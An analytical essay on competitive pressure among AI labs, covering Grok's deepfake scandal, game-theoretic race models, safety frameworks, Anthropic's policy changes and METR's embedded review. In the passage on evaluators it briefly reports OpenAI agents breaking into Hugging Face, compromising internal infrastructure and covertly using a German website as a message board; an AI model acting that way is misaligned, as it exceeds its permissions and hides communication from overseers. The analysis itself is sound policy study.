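The people harmed by Grok often weren't its customers. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts and apologised. The posts evidently didn't put off the US Department of Defense, which less than a week later announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A more serious failure followed around the turn of the year, when people used Grok to make and share undressed images of others, including sexualised images of children. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain what it had done to protect users. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation, as Mann (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever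 is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to cut off a site's advertisers and payment companies, or to block the site in Britain. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

Customers put little pressure on xAI over the images because the people who asked for them got what they wanted. Bengio and colleagues use such images as an example of market failure, since the company's costs don't include the harm to victims. Investors didn't turn away from xAI either. Three weeks after Ofcom opened its investigation, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

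Regulators had more reason to act, but the law and politics made acting harder. British law banned people from making and sharing explicit images of someone without consent. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* explained that it was less clear what should happen when a platform's own software produced such images. A US State Department official also warned Britain against banning X.

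In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. By mid-October, its investigation of X was entering the decision phase, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Grok had new limits by then, but Reuters found it could still produce images of people without their consent.

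OpenAI took four days to start undoing a change that embarrassed it in front of its users, while Grok's image problem was still unsolved after nine months. The companies may also differ in how much they care, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the market. But the victims of Grok's images had no subscription to cancel, and the possible fine was xAI's main financial reason to protect them. Suppose a company with £2 billion in revenue sees a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine, for an expected cost of £50 million. If the company cares only about money and the images pose no other financial risk, it will tolerate them whenever stopping them would cost more than that.

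## Allowing for competition between companies

Competition can make a company drop precautions that it would gladly pay for if it had no competitors. If a lab believes that a great deal depends on who builds the most powerful systems first, it has a reason to hurry even if nobody there cares about money. Mathematical models of such races help show when this pressure makes companies careless and when even a selfish company should resist it.

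### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a simple race that later papers still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
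- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

The number µ represents how much skill matters. If it is large, the teams' skill levels usually differ widely, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

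A founder's motives affect the model only through enmity. A founder who wants glory or power has high enmity, because a rival's success gives her neither, while one who only wants somebody to build safe AI has low enmity. But even a sincere founder who doesn't care about profit can have high enmity if she fears being ruled by a competitor, as Musk feared being ruled by DeepMind. The fear that a rival will cause an accident isn't part of enmity, because the rival's safety level already covers it.

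Suppose that two labs race, µ is 1, and neither lab knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one lab lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. With an enmity of 1, winning instead of losing is worth 0.8, so the lab gains 0.008. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The lab is therefore better off cutting safety, and so is its rival. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

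If their enmity is 0.5, the same cut gains each lab only 0.004, so both would rather add safety. They end up at complete safety, with no risk. For *n* teams, the level at which nobody wants to change is

s = µ / (e · n)

up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level, and doubling the number of teams halves it.

The result also depends on what the teams know. With µ at 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

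| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will take just enough risk to stay ahead. When the enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 more capable than its rival chooses a safety level of 0.2. The rival could then overtake it only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

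### One well-meaning lab among hostile ones

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their formulas don't show how much difference a single lab's good motives make. To find out, we can extend the example. Suppose a public-spirited lab has an enmity of 0, hostile labs have an enmity of 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability.

| Who is racing | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| One hostile lab | 0% |
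| One hostile lab and the public-spirited lab | 12% |
| Two hostile labs | 50% |
| Two hostile labs and the public-spirited lab | 54% |
| Three hostile labs | 67% |

Against one hostile rival, the public-spirited lab chooses complete safety. The rival can then choose a safety level of about 0.82 and still win two races in three. Against two hostile rivals, the public-spirited lab cuts its own safety to about 0.68. It would take no risk if it were alone, but it accepts some here because every race it wins keeps a more dangerous lab from winning.

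Adding this lab to two hostile ones raises the risk from 50% to 54%, but having it in place of a third hostile lab lowers the risk from 67% to 54%. As in the earlier tally, whether the lab lowers the risk depends on which lab, if any, it displaces. It may also lose its good motives and become a third hostile lab if its founders come to regard a rival's success as a disaster.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

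In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

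The paper also identifies a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well "hope to be the one that wins".

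Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others. A catastrophe costs every company 300, and its probability is 40% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60

A company would call off the whole race if it could. But if it only stays out itself, its expected loss is still 120. If it joins with a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected loss is 108, so it joins.

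If joining the race raised the probability of a catastrophe by more than 3.75 percentage points, even a company that cared only about itself would do better to stay out. A small firm that enters a crowded race may add less than that. OpenAI's early models probably added much more, so OpenAI had a weaker excuse than a latecomer has for saying that others would have raced anyway.

In the model, selfish firms also have a reason to ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone lets each firm spend more on safety without falling behind, so we can infer little about a lab's character from its public support for such a rule. Limits on resources have less predictable effects. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can reduce the danger, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but above the critical number of firms, more resources increase the danger.

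### When selfish firms slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Racing to Ruin* that AI companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They model two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each further step raises profits but might end the industry. A firm continues no matter what its rival does when the danger is low, but when the danger is high, it wants to stop as long as its rival stops too.

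Suppose another month of development would add 2% to all of a company's later profits but carry a 3% chance of ending them. If its rival has already stopped, the company should stop too, however selfish it is. If both are still developing and each can immediately see what the other does, either can safely stop first because it knows the other will follow. But if news of a stop arrives very late, both companies may race until a disaster is certain.

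Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. In the version of the model that includes this suspicion, both firms race to certain disaster if they have little trust in each other. If they have a lot, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

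In the second model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g*, where 1 is the firms' maximum speed. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability passes the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival's does.

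Suppose the rate of disaster is constant above the threshold. We can then find where the firms' behavior changes by comparing this rate with the profit growth from racing. If both firms race instead of keeping level with the threshold, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rate of disaster is lower than this, both firms race and cannot sustain restraint. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If the rate of disaster is higher than that, slowing down is better for a firm even when its rival always races.

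For example, suppose the threshold rises at half the maximum speed, α is 30% a year and β is 24%. If the danger is below 3% a year, both firms race. Above 15% a year, unrestrained racing by both can't last. Between 3% and 15%, the firms may either both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. In this middle range, slowing down doesn't help a firm if its rival keeps racing. In one of the paper's own examples, a leader earns 0.3448 by racing from the start, but 0.3396 if it lets its rival catch up and then has to race anyway.

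Faster safety research makes restraint easier because racing then adds less growth. If the threshold rises at 90% of the maximum speed, the turning points in the example fall to 0.6% and 3% a year. But a race can become harder to stop the longer it goes on, because a leader whose systems are already far above the threshold may lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

The last part of the paper covers models that a lab has built but not yet released. If rivals learn about these models only after a delay, a lab can break an agreement and build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint may then last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest a remedy called embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee and could report progress before a release.

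### A breakdown of the pressure to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to model the forces that make labs hurry. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but reaching the end of this period sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

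In the baseline case, the racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The difference comes from the contest for the prize and from an externality, since each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

Gan compares these forces by asking how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. For *N* racing labs, the required monthly reduction is

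N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's chances, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the total is about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule, only the discounting remains, so the labs accept a delay even if it removes much less danger.

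| Forces at work | Share of computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. The share of this gap that the contest explains depends on whether we remove the contest or the externality first, and neither order is the right one, because the two effects multiply each other. If we remove the contest first, the chance falls by 63 points, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. If we remove the externality first, the contest explains only 39%. The average is 65%.

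These figures are not estimates of how actual labs behave. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability, then chose the value of κ that produced this result. The contest's share is therefore whatever discounting and the externality leave unexplained. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that share falls to 44% on average. The labs' objective also leaves out what they earn from customers during the race.

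The model is useful for showing the limits of safety rules that ignore speed. If every lab must use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, partly because the labs also raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. He expects the race to continue because the accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

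### How people behaved in an experimental race

All these models assume that companies work out their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people actually behave, using 338 participants recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

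A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, many times what a single round paid. But players who won or tied could lose all their earnings. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 90% maximum, a player who won by choosing Unsafe every time had a 90% chance of losing everything.

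The data supported none of the main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% treatment later.

The clearest other pattern was that participants copied their opponents. When the players were level and a participant's own last choice had been Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of the participant choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

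Participants who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). After a participant had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being further ahead, not behind, made them slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

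The rules also gave the player who was behind more reason to gamble, because the loser faced no risk of a setback. In a real race, a catastrophe would harm the losers too. The experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but we can't tell from it how company leaders would act if an accident could kill them.

### When a company should hold back

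*Racing to the Precipice* may exaggerate the incentive to cut corners. In its model, when teams know one another's capabilities, a tiny reduction in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that the paper's result depends on this jump. In practice, doing slightly less safety work only slightly improves a lab's chance of being first, so the lab has to weigh that small gain against a small loss of safety.

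The post derives a rule for a lab with one rival. The lab should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of success) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − v · q

The lab's chance of success is the probability that its system will be safe if the lab wins. *v* is how much the lab values a rival's safe win compared with its own, and *q* is the rival's chance of success divided by the lab's.

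Suppose the lab has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of success. Moving some engineers would raise its chance of winning to 51%, a relative rise of 2%, but lower its chance of success to 79.6%, a relative fall of 0.5%. The left side of the rule is therefore 0.25.

| Value of a rival's safe win | Rival's chance of success | Right side of the rule | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|---|
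| 0.9 | 80% | 0.10 | Hold back |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.50 | Cut safety |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.55 | Cut safety |
| 0.9 | 96% | −0.08 | Hold back |

A company that fears an accident much more than a rival's safe win should therefore hold back if its rival is about as careful as it is. If the rival is much more careful, the company should add safety even if that makes it more likely to lose. A selfish company can have these priorities, since its owners would survive a rival's success and might even hold shares in the rival, as Google does in Anthropic.

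The third row of the table is less reassuring, because the lab has almost no enmity but still cuts safety when it thinks its rival is reckless. A lab that underestimates its rivals' precautions will therefore take risks it would avoid if it knew the truth. But a reckless rival doesn't always justify hurrying. In another of the post's examples, where the lab values its rival's win as much as its own, a commenter corrected the post's calculation and found that the lab should cut safety only if its initial chance of winning is below one in four.

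Another commenter objects that the post, like the older model, treats the race as a single contest. Labs earn money and attract investment each time they release a slightly better AI system, and they need both to pay for the next one. A lab that would hold back in the final race might therefore cut corners many times before then.

### Which conclusions survive

In most of the models, more competitors make a race more dangerous. Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because they make a weak team less likely to win by taking risks. By their formulas, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, a difference too small to be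 a good argument for starting another lab.

Hostility between companies raises the risk when they choose their precautions once, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the effect can be different when they observe and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint becomes possible at a lower level of danger if each firm loses more from its rival's progress. With β at 12% instead of 24%, the lower turning point in the earlier example would rise from 3% to 9% a year. If two firms' gains largely cancel out, they gain little when both race, so they give up less by slowing down.

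The claim that ignorance makes a race safer does not hold in general, because it depends on teams choosing only once and on tiny advantages deciding the winner. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because their firms use information to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. An embedded evaluator who reported only that a competitor was close behind might still make a lab hurry, but one who could also confirm that the competitor had slowed down would be much more useful.

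The models also disagree about whether rivals slow down when one lab does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to one lab's small step toward caution depends on the size of the prize. With *N* labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is less. The threshold is three times that value with three labs and fifteen times with five, so in a crowded field one lab's caution may lead the others to speed up.

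All of these models treat a company as a single decision-maker that knows how dangerous its work is. People in real companies disagree about both the danger and the goal, and their leaders can only guess at the probability of a catastrophe. These guesses can matter as much as motives. In the example with turning points at 3% and 15% a year, a chief executive who estimates the danger at 2% will want to race, while one who estimates it at 20% will want to slow down, even if both care only about profit.

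The models also leave out most smaller harms, such as fraud or sexualised images, which may bring a company lawsuits without ending the race. They mostly ignore the possibility that a lab could make its rivals safer by publishing its methods. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a losing team affects the winner's safety level only through competitive pressure.

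## Checking whether rivals copy safety measures or undercut them

A lab can also change its rivals' behaviour by example. Anthropic hopes to start a race to the top, in which others adopt precautions once a leading company shows that they are affordable. Looking back on its safety framework in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a contest in which companies have reasons "to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". Amodei had earlier hoped, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, that both companies and countries would build on one another's frameworks. He has also said that regulation, job seekers' preferences and sometimes customers' views would push rivals to follow.

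The claim doesn't depend on the rivals' motives. A company that cares only about money can be expected to copy a measure if it is cheap, if outsiders can see who lacks it, or if regulators, staff or customers have come to expect it. It can be expected to refuse a measure that delays its models or loses it a contract, unless leaving the measure out would cost more. The claim would be doubtful if rivals ignored cheap, visible measures, or if Anthropic dropped its own precautions to keep up with them.

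### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The general scheme came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR.

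OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic counts both as successes for its example. Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until February 2025, about 17 months after Anthropic. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five labs, had promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains the timing of Meta's and xAI's frameworks better than Anthropic's example does, although governments may have asked for frameworks partly because Anthropic had shown what one looked like.

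Even OpenAI's quick response is weak evidence of copying. The British government had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI might have written a framework anyway.

The spread of filters against biological weapons fits the claim better. In May 2025, Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers. These are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. OpenAI and other companies later adopted similar filters. Ordinary customers gain almost nothing from them, but no lab wants its model to help start an epidemic. Anthropic had also shown that the safeguards worked at what it calls reasonable cost, which made it harder for rivals to call them impractical.

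California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks through laws or official codes. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped shape these rules. If so, its example has influenced even companies that would never have followed it willingly, such as xAI, which rewrote its framework to comply. But the rules mainly require companies to have and publish a framework, so a company can comply with a fairly weak one.

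### The exceptions spread too

Anthropic's 2023 policy already included an emergency exception under which the company might loosen its restrictions if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but it broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. The company would have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act.

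Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other labs adopted them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Meta's framework covered only threats that its model would "uniquely enable", which left out threats that a rival's model already made possible.

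Each exception is reasonable on its own, because a lab protects few people by withholding a dangerous model if criminals can already download a similar one. But these exceptions can cause problems when several labs have them. Suppose one lab wrongly believes a rival is about to release a risky model, and so releases its own with weaker safeguards. The rival may then invoke its exception too. Both labs would have followed their frameworks, but the public would have two poorly protected models because of a mistake. Each lab decides for itself when its exception applies, so nobody outside can correct the mistake in time.

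### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if it paused while careless rivals carried on, those rivals would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

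The company gave other reasons in the post that accompanied the policy. Tests were much less decisive than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared before they ended. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards at the higher levels were probably beyond any single company, and RAND, a research organisation, had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

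Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

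Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic has not promised to delay when the race is close and at least one serious rival is careless. Anthropic says it fears this situation, and in models of racing, this is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

Critics answer that a pledge to stop matters only when stopping is expensive, so a pledge that lapses under competition is worth little. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft, worried that without a fixed threshold to act as an alarm, the danger could rise gradually with no moment at which anybody has to stop. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

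Anthropic is right that an honest promise is better than one it expects to break, but it gave up the old pledge before finding out whether a real pause would have persuaded anyone else to act. It had once hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and other labs. A company that gave up revenue from its best model because of a test result would have shown its alarm much more convincingly than one that published the result and carried on. Whether rivals would have slowed down is uncertain, and race models give conflicting predictions.

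### The Pentagon dispute

Three days after Anthropic changed its policy, it lost the US government as a customer because it refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too.

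Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI took the work that Anthropic had refused, which looked like undercutting, though Altman said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Critics doubted that the wording would bind the department, since much of it relied on existing law. A few days later, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added clearer language against domestic surveillance.

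OpenAI copied part of the restriction after its staff and the public objected to the deal. How Anthropic's refusal affected safety depends on how the terms it wanted differ from the terms the department finally got. If OpenAI's limits work as well in practice as Anthropic's would have, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to establish them. If they don't, the department still has a capable model for the uses Anthropic refused, and the main change is the supplier.

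The dispute also exposes a weakness in the race-to-the-top argument, which assumes that customers, regulators and recruits will reward a careful lab or at least punish a careless one. In this case, a very large government customer punished Anthropic for its restriction. Anthropic's refusal was highly visible, but visibility doesn't help a safety measure spread if rivals can see that the company that introduced it lost a contract as a result.

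### The promise to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the development of AI. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), he said that labs should host embedded evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, and that Anthropic would do so even if others did not. Altman posted the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would follow.

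This promise spread in an afternoon, much faster than the frameworks, which had taken months. OpenAI had strong reasons to match it. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, more than 15 states were investigating, and a US senator had just announced an inquiry. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Refusing would have attracted a lot of attention, and matching the promise took only a social media post.

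Cooperating with evaluators is harder for a lab when they ask for something it would rather keep private. OpenAI had already invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it gave them limited data, and they called their review "brief". NPR reports that OpenAI did not involve outside investigators when it examined how agents had compromised part of its own infrastructure. Another group of researchers found that OpenAI agents had used a German website as a message board from May onwards. The company appeared to know about this and had not disclosed it. An evaluator working inside the lab could have found and reported both incidents, but only with access to the right logs and permission to tell someone.

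Outside assessment had already spread to most of the five labs before September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the danger from AI agents that work inside the labs. Anthropic also let METR review the section on AI that automates research in its first risk report under the new policy. METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

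### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's most ambitious review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

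METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
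| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure is a good reason for caution. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on tasks that are harder to check.

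METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

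Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Its own staff disagreed about some of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

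Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and here both favor redaction, so we can't tell which one mattered more. He also said that the review began well before the September pledge and was separate from it, but that it showed why such evaluators were a good idea.

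The review did reveal uncertainty that Anthropic's own publications had obscured. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

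The difference between just under two and just over two matters because version 3.0 of the company's own policy calls a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's figures don't show whether it has. If the speed of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone has raised the speed to 1.8 times the old rate. The old rate also covers a different period from the policy's, and METR says it may have been unusually slow.

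If Anthropic accepted that it had crossed the threshold, its promises about competitors would apply, but they would probably not make it pause. Anthropic would need either clear evidence that no competitor was close or strong evidence that all close competitors had contained the risk. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its own automated researcher, which counts against the first condition. Embedded evaluators at several labs could supply either kind of evidence, so they might give Anthropic's promises a force they now lack.

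### Adler's argument for a minimum standard

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts that competition sometimes improves safety. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and a rival with the same fault then has to find a fix too. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. He uses the term "adoption problem" for the challenge of getting every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices, and cites Meta's 17-month delay in publishing a framework as an example. He wants governments to raise the minimum standard while companies compete to exceed it.

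One company that undercuts the others on safety can cancel out their improvements. Suppose, hypothetically, that five labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If four of them copy a measure that halves their risk, the total falls to 5.9%. But if the fifth lab also triples its own risk to 6% in order to catch up, the total is 9.7%, slightly higher than at the start. Counting companies would suggest a race to the top, because four out of five adopted the measure, even though the total risk rose.

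Adler notes that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top would be enough. Version 3.0 says third parties should ideally oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis, but emphasis can affect policy, because a legislator who believes the market already rewards caution has less reason to pass a law.

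### Which measures spread

The record since 2023 fits the prediction about self-interested rivals fairly well.

| Measure | What other labs did | Cost to a lab that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | All five now have one | Low |
| Filters against biological weapons | OpenAI and some others followed | Moderate |
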